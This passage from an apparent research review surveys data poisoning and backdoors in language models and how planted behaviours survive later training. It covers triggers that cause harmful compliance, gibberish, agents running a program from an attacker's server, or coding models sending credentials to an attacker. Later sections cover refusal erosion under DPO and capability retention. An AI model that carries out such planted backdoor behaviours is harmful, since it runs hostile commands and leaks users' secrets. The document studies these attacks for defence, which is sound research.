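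Compliance with harmful requests was the only behaviour that did not persist, and the researchers conclude that safety training overwrote it. The trigger still often made the model's answer break down into incoherent text. The researchers suggest that their models, which had only about 5% of OLMo's full pretraining, may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer.

Another possible reason, as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, is that a base model normally continues a harmful prompt with harmful text, so it has no refusals for a trigger to switch off. It could therefore learn to imitate the poisoned conversations without linking its compliance to the trigger. Safety training would then teach it to refuse whether or not the trigger was there.

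### A fixed number of documents, and slow decay

Souly and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs to control a share of the corpus or only a fixed number of documents. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A backdoor that makes the model output gibberish did not work with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

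None of these models went through post-training. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, less than half the smallest dose that clearly survived in Zhang and colleagues' experiments (1 million tokens). It is therefore unknown whether a backdoor from so few documents would survive SFT.

Souly and colleagues measured how a backdoor decays under further pretraining. They resumed training the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights and planted a backdoor that makes it switch from English to German. A base model can already show this behaviour, so they could measure it before and after. Once the trigger worked almost every time, they continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The success rate fell slowly. In one run it fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further drop of the same size takes many times more training.

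Backdoors that started with nearly equal success rates decayed at different speeds, depending on how densely the researchers had packed the poisoned text into training. The researchers tested only three settings and found no rule, but the result is consistent with the theoretical point that two models with the same score can differ in how easily later training changes them. Clean training also quickly stopped the model from reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which made the backdoor harder to notice well before it became much weaker.

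Fine-tuning against the behaviour worked far faster. The researchers fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the attack's success rate fell to near zero within 250 updates. Real safety training is less targeted because it covers many behaviours and its designers don't know what an attacker has planted.

### Agents that run commands

An agent can do more damage than a chatbot because a computer carries out the commands it writes. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned pretraining data can affect these commands. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and repeated each run with three random seeds. They then used clean SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning to turn the models into command-line agents.

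The planted behaviour was producing a command that runs a program from the attacker's server. One trigger was a rare string of characters in material that the agent reads. The other was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, which a user might type without any attacker involved. The table gives the percentage of triggered prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, averaged over the seeds. The last column gives the percentage of single attempts that succeeded.

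| Trigger | Weights | Base model | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | Single attempts, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 8.0 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 | 0.7 |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 2.9 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 | 10.9 |
| File path | 4 billion | 30.2 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 | 50.9 |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
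| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

Clean models never produced the command, so retention in the largest model from the end of SFT to the end of reinforcement learning was 1.01 for the file path and 0.80 for the rare string. Retention across SFT is not meaningful because the base models had not yet learned the conversation format. In most of them, the backdoor was a latent difference that harmless SFT brought out. SFT may also have weakened the backdoor, but these scores don't measure how much.

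Counting the best of 32 attempts is reasonable if an attacker gets many chances, but it makes a weak backdoor look stronger and hides how unevenly it works across prompts. In the largest model, 1.8% of single attempts with the rare string succeeded. If every prompt had the same chance, around 40% of prompts would have produced at least one success in 32 attempts. Only 10.5% did, so the successes came from a small group of prompts.

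With the file path, the final rate for the 1.7-billion-weight model also varied widely with the seed, from 24% to 84% across three otherwise identical runs.

The results in the table come from documents that described the rule in ordinary prose. Documents that demonstrated it in sample conversations, as Zhang and colleagues did, worked much less well. In the largest model, their final rates were 3.2% for the file path and zero for the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that prose gives the model a belief about what a situation requires, which clean post-training never corrects, whereas later conversations overwrite a pattern learned from conversations. The prose documents were also more varied, with 50 styles compared with 20 for the conversations, which may explain part of the gap.

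### Triggers installed after pretraining

Two studies found that triggers added later in training survived much less. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the SFT data of four models of 1.7 to 8 billion weights so that a trigger made them comply with harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) was enough for a success rate above 90% after SFT. Clean DPO then brought the rate close to zero in every model, as did clean training with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that here used a reward model trained on human preferences.

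Sanderson and colleagues describe the backdoor as deactivated rather than eliminated. Their main evidence is that poisoned SFT data made a later poisoned stage more effective. For example, poisoned preference data had almost no effect through PPO alone, but worked in the larger models when the SFT data were also poisoned. But those runs didn't test whether the backdoor could survive a clean stage. In the one experiment that did, clean DPO came between poisoned SFT and poisoned PPO, and the PPO stage did not restore the backdoor. Clean DPO may therefore have removed more of the backdoor than "deactivated" suggests.

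In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used 2,345 triggered examples to train finished coding models to send private credentials to an attacker when a trigger appeared. They then applied clean SFT and reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

| Weights | Before clean training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100%* | 8% | 7% |
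| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

\* Each rate in the table comes from 100 triggered prompts.

Retention was between 0.07 and 0.20 in SFT and close to 1 in reinforcement learning, where the changes amount to a single prompt. This matches the theoretical expectation that SFT overwrites more, but the cause is unclear because SFT ran for 3,000 updates and reinforcement learning for 150. The rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning when the trigger was placed earlier in the task, but Zhan and colleagues tested too few prompts to rule out chance.

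### Stage, dose or rarity

The stage at which the poison enters cannot fully explain whether its effects survive. Zhang and colleagues poisoned pretraining data to make models comply with harmful requests, and that behavior disappeared, while the backdoors that *Sleeper Agents* added after pretraining survived.

The experiments used very different doses of poisoned data. Sanderson and colleagues used at most 180 poisoned SFT examples in the runs where the trigger vanished, while the main pretraining experiments used about 100 million poisoned tokens. Dose matters when the behaviour stays the same. When Hu and colleagues cut the poisoned share from 0.1% to 0.01%, the final rate for the rare string in one 4-billion-parameter model fell from 20.0% to 0.8%. But dose alone doesn't determine whether a behaviour persists, since Zhang and colleagues gave all four behaviours the same dose and only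 three persisted.

The rare string did worse than the file path, although by the coverage argument a rare trigger should last because nothing in the later data resembles it. The comparison is imperfect because the file path appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading a program is a natural step. A trigger also usually appears inside a familiar kind of request, which later training may cover even if it never includes the trigger.

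Whether a backdoor survives seems to depend more on what later training teaches about the surrounding request than on how rare the trigger is. Zhang, Hu and Sanderson and their colleagues all used preference pairs from HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers. Many of these pairs directly discourage compliance with harmful requests, and such compliance disappeared in both studies that planted it. The pairs contain little about shell commands, and DPO hardly changed the agents' backdoor.

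Even so, a backdoor can fade without training that directly opposes it. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, then trained it on 100,000 harmless examples, after which the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. By contrast, the agents' backdoor was strong after SFT on about 150,000 examples, nearly half of which involved terminal commands or code.

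This suggests that triggers from brief fine-tuning are more fragile than those from pretraining, as the elasticity theory predicts. But the difference in dose is large enough to explain the pattern on its own. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would plant the same behaviour with the same number of poisoned tokens in one model during pretraining and in another during SFT, then give both identical post-training.

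### From triggers to broad dispositions

Unlike a trigger, a disposition such as honesty affects answers to ordinary prompts, so each of the many ordinary prompts in post-training can strengthen or weaken it. The planted behaviours were also simple, often a fixed command or random characters. Hu and colleagues leave open whether a behaviour that a model cannot produce by memorising a string would last as well.

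The size of effect needed to show survival also differs. In one run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string still produced the harmful command on 1.4% of prompts, which is a clear remnant when the control scores zero. A 1.4-point difference in how often two models deceive users could easily be chance.

The planted preferences and false facts come closest to a disposition because they need no trigger and affect every user. But each concerned a single comparison, such as which of two companies makes better printers, and was tested by checking which of two prepared answers the model assigned a higher probability. Ordinary post-training includes little that would change such beliefs. Evidence on broad dispositions has to come from experiments that implant them, such as those with synthetic documents about AI behaviour. The failure of a trigger taught with 90 examples also does not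 imply that a disposition taught across billions of tokens would disappear.

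## Changing only the last stretch of pretraining

Researchers can fork one partly trained checkpoint and vary only the last text it trains on before SFT, which takes less compute than pretraining a model twice. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) used this design to test whether models that behave alike after SFT can still respond differently to the next stage. In their main comparison, a model that finished pretraining on safety-related text refused harmful requests no more often after SFT than one that finished on ordinary web pages, but it lost fewer of those refusals during DPO.

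### Six branches from one checkpoint

Lu and colleagues started from a checkpoint of the 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 at 49 billion tokens, little more than 1% of the way through its pretraining. They trained six copies of it further, each on 500 million tokens from a different source, and they call this stretch the final window.

Two branches used general web text from the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM collections, whose pages were filtered differently. One used web pages about mathematics, and another used synthetic educational text. The "normative" branch used writing about how AI systems should behave, including OpenAI's Model Spec and surveys of what users value. The safety branch used harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques or revisions of those drafts. The safety corpus had only 219 million distinct tokens, so the branch went through it 2.3 times.

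Every branch then received the same SFT on 100,000 examples, some of which teach refusal, and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset that uses AI feedback to choose the better response. The pairs reward helpfulness and do not target safety, so any loss of refusals is a side effect. Lu and colleagues repeated SFT, DPO and testing with three random seeds, but did not vary the seed for the final window of pretraining. Chance variation in that window could therefore explain some of the difference between branches.

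### Refusal erosion and protection

The main tests use three sets of harmful requests: AdvBench (520 requests), BeaverTails (1,000) and XSTest-unsafe (200). A response counts as a refusal if one of ten phrases, such as "I cannot", appears in its first 300 characters. This method is crude, but WildGuard, a trained classifier, gave the same label for 97–99% of responses.

For branch c and test b, let s be the percentage of requests that the model refuses. Refusal erosion is the fall in this percentage during the stage after SFT:

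$$E_b(c)=s_b^{\text{SFT}}(c)-s_b^{\text{post}}(c)$$

Protection is the erosion that a branch avoids compared with the FineWeb-Edu branch, which serves as the control:

$$P_b(c)=E_b(\text{web})-E_b(c)$$

During DPO, the refusal rate on XSTest-unsafe fell by 51.9 points for the web branch and 35.7 points for the safety branch. The safety branch's drop was therefore 16.2 points smaller, a difference of about 32 of the 200 requests.

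Protection is the gap between a branch and its control after the later stage, minus the gap before that stage. Retention divides the first gap by the second, so it is unreliable when the two branches start almost level. Protection can still be used in that case.

The table gives the erosion during DPO in percentage points, and the last column includes the standard deviation across the three seeds. "No window" is the 49-billion-token checkpoint with SFT and DPO applied directly. BeaverTails shared 196 prompts with the sources of the safety corpus, so Lu and colleagues removed overlapping prompts from these results.

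| Test | No window | Web | Safety | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 ± 0.5 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 ± 1.2 |
| XSTest-unsafe | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 ± 1.2 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 ± 0.9 |

After SFT, the web branch refused 89.5% of requests on average and the safety branch 88.2%. DPO lowered these rates to 57.3% and 64.2%, so the safety branch went from 1.3 points behind to 6.9 points ahead. This is an unusually clear example of a latent difference, as defined earlier, because the safety branch did not refuse more often than the web branch after SFT.

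The branches match only approximately after SFT. A test of the difference in refusal between the web and safety branches gave p = 0.069, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Comparing all six branches at once gave an F statistic of 3.3, which for 18 runs corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04, so the branches did differ a little. The MMLU scores are weak evidence that the branches match on general ability, because the finished web and safety branches scored 25.8% and 25.2%, and guessing among the four options would give 25%.

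### Why equal updates might remove different amounts

If DPO had shifted both branches' log-odds equally, as in the ideal theory of preference training, the safety branch would have refused about 54% of requests, 10 percentage points below the observed rate. But the preference data presumably cover few harmful requests, so the theory may not apply here.

The curvature explanation fits better. DPO changed each branch's weights by about 0.17%, but the web branch lost more of its refusals, which would be expected if its weights were in a region where small changes affect refusal more. However, this check used a single seed, and updates of equal size can still differ in direction.

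DPO changed the safety branch's outputs slightly less than the web branch's. On held-out preference pairs, the approximate KL divergence between the models before and after DPO was 10% smaller for the safety branch, while its refusals eroded 25% less. A probe of the refusal direction in the activations did not cleanly separate the two branches. Lu and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

### What the text has to contain

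Additional training on web text slightly reduced the average erosion of refusals, from 37.8 points to 32.2, and the safety text reduced it by another 8.2 points. Neither DCLM nor the mathematical text protected refusals better than the web branch did, so a better web filter or just any specialised content probably would not be enough.

The normative text helped slightly on AdvBench and XSTest-unsafe but made erosion worse on BeaverTails. It contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text did, so memorised phrases probably don't explain the protection. Lu and colleagues suggest that DPO removes refusals less easily when the model has trained on text that pairs harmful situations with reasons for caution. Their keyword counts, from 4,000 documents in each corpus, are consistent with this idea but cannot establish it.

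The synthetic educational text strongly protected refusals on XSTest-unsafe, even though it contained no deliberate safety material. It gave some protection on BeaverTails but little on AdvBench. The average refusal rate after DPO did not differ significantly between this branch and the safety branch (p = 0.59). Three seeds are too few to conclude that the two branches were equally good, but the result weakens the claim that safety content is what matters. The style of synthetic text, such as its explanatory tone, might contribute. The safety corpus consists partly of existing datasets rewritten as critiques and revisions, so a useful further control would be to rewrite harmless material in a similar way.

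### The order control

Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on the same 500 million tokens of DCLM and 500 million tokens of safety text, but in opposite orders, to separate the effect of the text's content from that of its position. Both branches then went through the usual SFT and DPO.

| Order | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest-unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM, then safety | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 |
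| Safety, then DCLM | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 |

The figures are again points of refusal lost during DPO. When the safety text came first, refusal fell about as much as in the web branch on AdvBench and XSTest-unsafe, and more on BeaverTails. Another 500 million tokens of web text were evidently enough to remove the protection.

This is more direct evidence on timing than Tice and colleagues' late insertion or Sam and colleagues' different start times, where earlier insertion also meant more material in total. Here the amount is the same, and the early text stops before pretraining ends. The apparently opposite advice in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), to add specialist data as early in pretraining as possible, is for data that the developer will use again in fine-tuning, whereas DPO on helpfulness pairs does not repeat the safety text.

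The order control implies that in a pipeline such as OLMo 3's, safety text placed only in midtraining could lose its protective effect during the long-context stage that follows. Replaying midtraining data in that stage might prevent this, but Lu and colleagues did not test a mixed final window, so it is unclear whether safety text would still protect refusals if it made up only a small part of the final data.

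### Reinforcement learning, human preferences and Pythia

Lu and colleagues also replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on arithmetic, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Like OLMo 3's RLVR, this method scores answers against a group average, but it also included a KL penalty. One task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers between 1 and 1,000. The other, Countdown, was to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. Each task had 4,000 training problems.

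Both branches learned the tasks about equally well. On greatest common divisors, accuracy rose from near zero to 59.4% for the web branch and 58.7% for the safety branch. On Countdown, it reached 40.0% and 39.8%. But the web branch lost much more of its refusal behaviour after training on either task, even though the reward had nothing to do with safety.

Two more experiments used DPO. One replaced UltraFeedback with about 20,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. The other repeated the web and safety branches on a 1-billion-weight Pythia model, forked after about 50 billion tokens of pretraining. The last column below shows protection as a share of the web branch's loss, calculated from the reported averages.

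| Model and later stage | Web loss | Safety loss | Protection | Share of loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, DPO on UltraFeedback | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 ± 0.9 | 25% |
| OLMo 2, DPO on Chatbot Arena | 9.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 ± 0.4 | 25% |
| OLMo 2, GRPO on common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 | 10.8 ± 1.0 | 64% |
| OLMo 2, GRPO on Countdown | 18.2 | 10.5 | 7.7 ± 3.4 | 42% |
| Pythia, DPO on UltraFeedback | 25.3 | 10.5 | 14.8 ± 1.5 | 58% |

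The two DPO runs on OLMo 2 avoided the same share of the loss, although their results look very different in percentage points. The Chatbot Arena run had only about 160 updates, compared with 469 for UltraFeedback, and removed less refusal overall. Lowering the DPO learning rate also reduced erosion in both branches, but a gap remained between them.

In Pythia, the branches were less well matched after SFT. The safety branch fell from 79.6% to 69.1%, and the web branch from 84.3% to 59.0%. The safety branch's lower starting rate may have exaggerated the protection, because it had less room to fall, but it cannot explain why that branch finished 10 points ahead.

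The Pythia result also makes it less of a concern that each final window was trained only once, because it required new runs of both windows. Lu and colleagues separately rebuilt the OLMo 2 safety branch with a single pass through the 219 million tokens. The rebuilt branch lost 7.9 points on AdvBench and 35.3 on XSTest-unsafe, while the original lost 7.2 and 35.7 in the same set of tests. Chance in a single window is therefore unlikely to explain the main contrast, but it could still explain the smaller differences among the other corpora.

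### What the retained refusals cost

The safety branch also kept more refusals that a developer would want to remove. OR-Bench-Hard consists of safe or borderline requests that models tend to refuse wrongly. In the run that Lu and colleagues used to check their refusal detector, the safety branch's refusal rate fell 13.5 points less than the web branch's on these requests and 11.3 points less on the benchmark's toxic ones. DPO normally corrects some excessive refusal, and the safety text seems to have weakened that correction too. This side effect may be avoidable, since the two Pythia branches both refused about 38% of OR-Bench-Hard requests after DPO.

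The safety branch was also slightly less capable, averaging 40.2% on four general tests after DPO, compared with 41.1% for the web branch. The gap was already there after SFT, so the safety text itself probably caused it.

The additional refusals also did not clearly make the outputs safer. WildGuard's ratings of whether responses were harmful differed at most weakly between the branches. A small model with so little pretraining may often fail to give useful help with a harmful request even when it doesn't refuse. How useful the retained refusals are in practice would depend on whether they prevent more harm in a model that can give such help.

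Other traits did not show a consistent effect. The ranking of the branches on sycophancy changed with the scoring method, and tests of persona and values showed no coherent pattern.

### Judging a checkpoint before the next stage

A developer choosing between the web and safety branches by their scores after SFT would have had a slight reason to pick the web branch. That would have been the wrong choice if the aim was to keep refusals through DPO. The developer would also have needed to know how much the next stage would change each model, which scores after SFT don't measure.

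Reinforcement learning on maths poses a similar problem. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) found that scores after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in scores after reinforcement learning in one set of Llama models. *No Second Run* (2026) reports that base-model scores also do not reflect differences in what checkpoints gain from post-training.

The most direct remedy is a short trial of the next stage. The trial can probably be short because, in the Chatbot Arena experiment, about 160 DPO updates were enough to separate the branches in the same order as the full run. It should use data similar to what the developer plans to use, and should measure refusals of both harmless and harmful requests. Lu and colleagues recommend publishing the last data a model trained on, which would help outside developers decide which behaviours to test.

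Better tests might also find such differences without any trial, since Lu and colleagues showed only that their branches matched on a handful of standard benchmarks. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, compared OLMo 3 checkpoints on problems where a tempting pattern leads to the wrong answer. In one test, the answers to a series of example sums run 1, 2, 3, and the model must calculate the next sum instead of continuing the count. The 32-billion-weight model scored 81% at 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% at 2.19 trillion and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion, while its scores on common benchmarks stayed stable.

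Wen and colleagues used these tests to pick a checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens that generalised well and one at 4.9 trillion that generalised badly. They gave both the same post-training. After training on maths, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA and the later one 29.8%. After general SFT with 1,000 safety examples, the earlier checkpoint resisted 53% of prefilling attacks and the later one 21%. In these attacks, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer to a harmful request. The earlier checkpoint also did better than the final pretraining and midtraining checkpoints.

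These results extend one part of Lu and colleagues' argument to models trained on trillions of tokens. Even at that scale, checkpoints with similar benchmark scores can respond very differently to post-training. But the two checkpoints came from a single run on shuffled text, and nobody had deliberately changed the data between them, so the results don't show whether safety text would protect refusals at that scale. That two checkpoints can differ this much by accident is also a good reason for future experiments to repeat the final window with several data orders.

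### The same dose after more pretraining

Forking at 49 billion tokens is convenient for research but differs greatly from how developers train finished models. Lu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison at later checkpoints of OLMo 2 with the same 500-million-token window. They also tried smaller windows at the original fork. The protection figures are averages over the three tests, including overlapping prompts, so the first is 9.1 rather than 8.2.

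| Tokens before the fork | Final window | Window ÷ earlier tokens | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 500 million | 1.02% | 9.1 |
| 504 billion | 500 million | 0.099% | 3.0 |
| 4.001 trillion | 500 million | 0.0125% | about 0.5 |
| 49 billion | 50 million | 0.102% | clear |
| 49 billion | 5 million | 0.010% | near zero |

Lu and colleagues conclude that protection depends on the relative dose, meaning the size of the window as a share of the training before it. The smaller windows at the original fork support this because they reduce the dose without changing the starting model. But five million tokens is also very little training in absolute terms, so that window's failure to protect doesn't show that protection depends on the ratio.

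The result at 504 billion tokens is also too noisy to establish that the protection declines gradually. Its standard deviation across three seeds was 4.5 points, larger than the estimated protection of 3.0 points. The true effect at that stage could be zero or as large as at the first fork.

At 4 trillion tokens, refusals eroded much less. After DPO, the web branch still refused 85.1% of requests on average and the safety branch 83.5%, well above either branch from the early fork. Even if the web branch had refused every request after SFT, it could have lost only 15 points. At the early fork, the safety branch avoided about a quarter of the web branch's loss, which here would be at most about 4 points. The fall in protection from 9.1 points to 0.5 is therefore probably due to both less erosion and a weaker protective effect.

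The released OLMo 2 model's safety score also fell only a little after SFT. *OLMo 2 0425 1B Instruct*, Ai2's description of the finished model, gives a score of 93.2 after SFT, 89.9 after DPO and 87.6 after reinforcement learning. The tests and post-training data differ from those of Lu and colleagues, but the total fall of 5.6 points suggests that the early fork makes refusals look more fragile than they are in a fully trained model.

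A relatively small amount of data can still matter for other behaviours. The documents about AI conduct that Tice and colleagues added late in pretraining amounted to only about 0.09% of the tokens that came before them, yet much of their effect survived SFT and DPO. Those documents directly taught the choices that the test measured, whereas the safety text in Lu and colleagues' experiment changed only how well the model retained what it learned later. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) adds that the best share of specialised data depends on when a developer introduces it, so a share that works at one point in training may not work at another.

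A normal midtraining stage is large enough to provide the relative dose of safety text that worked at the early fork. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B* lists 50 billion tokens of midtraining after 4 trillion of pretraining, a ratio of 1.25%. But if safety text made up 1% of that midtraining data, that would be 500 million tokens, the amount that had almost no effect at 4 trillion. Matching the early fork's dose would take about 40 billion tokens of safety text, or more than 180 passes through the existing corpus. A fair test at this scale would need far more distinct safety text and a post-training recipe that removes enough refusals to reveal any protection.

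## Whether capabilities learned early are kept

A developer might add mathematics or chemistry to pretraining for any of three benefits. The model may still have the ability after later training on other things. It may lose the ability but relearn it faster than a model that never had it. Or, with further training on the subject, it may become better at it than a model without the early data could.

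Each benefit needs its own test. Researchers measure retention by training the model on something else and then testing the original ability. They measure relearning by training the model on the lost ability again and counting how much training it needs. They compare ceilings by training both models on the subject until neither improves. Most studies include only one of these tests, and some report its result as if it came from another.

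### Fine-tuning from successive checkpoints

*Amuro & Char* (Sun and Dredze, 2024), an early study of this kind, fine-tuned checkpoints from throughout the pretraining of a 1-billion-weight OLMo model, using 6,000 examples for each task. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the base model never improved during pretraining. After fine-tuning, however, later checkpoints did better than earlier ones, up to about step 424,000. Pretraining had evidently taught the model something useful for the task that prompting alone did not bring out. Every checkpoint was trained on the examples for the same three passes, so the later ones may have learned the task faster, or they may have been able to reach higher scores however long they were trained.

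Fine-tuning on classification tasks also lowered the model's scores on writing tasks such as summarisation, by an average of 61%. Training on writing tasks left classification scores almost unchanged, but the base model's classification scores were already close to chance, so they could not fall much. Some of the 61% drop may also come from a change in how the model responds, since a model that has learned to reply with a single label will write poor summaries even if it is still able to write good ones.

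Springer, Goyal and colleagues report in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) that, beyond a certain point, further pretraining keeps improving the base model but makes the fine-tuned model worse. They call this catastrophic overtraining. It arises because changes to the model's weights do more damage the longer it has been pretrained. Their theoretical analysis implies that the problem is worst when the fine-tuning task is very different from pretraining, and that limiting the size of the updates may not prevent it in this case.

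The two findings are compatible. A model with more pretraining can have more knowledge that helps with a new task and still lose more of its old abilities while learning it.

### Reinforcement learning before pretraining ends

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics. They then trained successive checkpoints with reinforcement learning alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning. All three methods used maths problems and ran until training converged, so the results are better evidence of the best performance each checkpoint can reach than results from a fixed amount of fine-tuning.

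After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. The 18% figure is from the best of four random seeds, according to an earlier blog post by the researchers, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), and some runs from such early checkpoints did not improve at all. From about 10 billion tokens onward, reinforcement learning alone matched SFT followed by reinforcement learning when the model had one attempt at each problem.

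On MATH, a set of competition-level problems, reinforcement learning alone did worse than SFT. Bansal and colleagues pretrained two new models to try to close the gap. One had 4 billion weights and was trained on the same text as the original. The other was the same size as the original but was trained on an additional 10 billion tokens of text rich in maths and reasoning. The larger model scored higher than the original both before and after reinforcement learning, but its gain from reinforcement learning was no larger. With the additional text, the gain was much larger, and reinforcement learning matched SFT.

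This suggests that early data can increase how much a model gains from later training. However, a model's gain over its own starting score does not measure its ceiling, and the larger model's ceiling also rose. The model with more maths text also had 20% more pretraining overall. A control trained on another 10 billion tokens of general text would show how much of the improvement came from the maths content.

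The researchers also found that a checkpoint's score before reinforcement learning broadly predicted its score afterwards when they counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts was right. The checkpoints varied widely in ability, which made this prediction easier than choosing between two similar finished models. They cite work by Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue on how the ability a model needs to benefit from reinforcement learning is related to its basic skills and the difficulty of the problems.

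SFT on maths lowered scores on six general benchmarks by an average of 4–8 points, while reinforcement learning left them essentially unchanged. This agrees with RL's Razor, the account that training on a model's own answers causes less forgetting. When Bansal and colleagues ran both methods together and averaged their updates at each step, the model also kept its general scores. So the SFT data need not cause forgetting if something else keeps the model close to where it started.

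### Mixing post-training data into pretraining

*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of retention. The researchers pretrained models with 135 million weights on about 10 billion tokens, mostly from the web corpus C4, then post-trained them on a specialist dataset and finally fine-tuned them on 200 million tokens of different data. In the main experiment, the specialist data were texts about music and the final data were about chemistry. The researchers varied how much of the music data they also mixed into pretraining, from none to all of it.

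The researchers measured the loss on held-out music text immediately after post-training and again after the chemistry stage. They used loss because models this small score close to chance on most benchmarks. Post-training continued until the loss on held-out music text stopped falling, so every model had the chance to learn the music data as well as it could.

The share of music in pretraining had almost no effect on the first measurement, but after the chemistry stage, the models that had seen more music in pretraining had a lower music loss. This held for music datasets of 30, 150 and 300 million tokens. As with refusals in the previous section, the difference appeared only after the last stage.

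The models with early exposure had also seen more music tokens in total. To remove this difference, Feng and colleagues gave every model exactly one pass through the music data and varied only how that data was split between pretraining and post-training. Moving data into pretraining raised the loss immediately after post-training but lowered it after the chemistry stage. This is good evidence that the timing of exposure matters as well as the amount.

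Feng and colleagues conclude that the best division lies between the two extremes, but they also report that the final music loss kept improving as more of the data moved into pretraining. A developer who cared only about that loss might therefore do best to put all the data there, while one who also needs the model to perform well before fine-tuning would do better to divide it.

The benefit remained when the researchers varied the learning rates and other settings and compared the best trade-offs each approach could reach. It appeared in all four combinations of datasets they tried with the small models. In models with 1 billion weights, pretrained on 20 billion tokens, early exposure again helped retain music. It also helped retain Tülu 3, a modern instruction dataset that mixes chat, maths, code and safety data, but made no noticeable difference to how well the models retained FLAN, an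 older instruction dataset.

The ranking of the approaches in the 1-billion-parameter models was clear after 6% of the final stage and did not change afterwards. This supports judging a checkpoint with a short trial of the next stage. All the final stages used supervised fine-tuning, so it is still unclear whether early exposure also protects an ability during DPO or reinforcement learning.

Feng and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the released 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. They fine-tuned its SFT checkpoint on chemistry and measured how much worse it became at predicting 50,000 of its own SFT examples. Its predictions worsened less on examples that the base model had already predicted well. Among examples that the SFT model predicted equally well, those more familiar to the base model showed about a quarter as much forgetting as the less familiar ones. However, the researchers did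 not vary the pretraining data, and the familiar examples may simply contain more ordinary language, which training on chemistry text would also reinforce.

### Why an early start might protect an ability

Feng and colleagues explain the result with a model simple enough to analyse exactly, a linear network with two layers. Springer and colleagues used the same approach to study overtraining. The network consists of separate features, and the strength of feature i is the product of one weight from each layer, a_i b_i. If a task needs strength σ_i, the feature contributes this much to the loss:

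$$L_i=c_i\,(a_ib_i-\sigma_i)^2,\qquad \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial a_i}=2c_i\,(a_ib_i-\sigma_i)\,b_i$$

Here c_i measures how much the data use the feature. The slope for b_i has the same form, with a_i as the last factor. If both weights are zero, both slopes are zero, so training never strengthens the feature, even if it would be useful. If the data do not use the feature at all, c_i is zero and training does not change it.

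The theory distinguishes specialised features, which are useful only for the post-training data, from shared features, which every stage uses but needs at different strengths. Specialised features don't help with ordinary pretraining data, so they stay near zero and post-training cannot develop them. The network has to learn the new subject by changing shared features, which the next stage changes back. If pretraining includes some data on the subject, the specialised features begin to develop, and later training on other subjects doesn't change them.

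To illustrate the effect with an invented example, suppose the post-training task needs a shared feature at strength 3 and a specialised one at 0.5, while both pretraining and the final stage need the shared feature at 1. Suppose also that post-training stops when the loss reaches 0.25, and that c = 1 for both features on the post-training task.

| | Shared feature | Specialised feature | Loss on the post-training task |
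|---|---|---|---|
| No early exposure, after post-training | 3.0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Early exposure, after post-training | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| No early exposure, after the final stage | 1.0 | 0 | 4.25 |
| Early exposure, after the final stage | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.00 |

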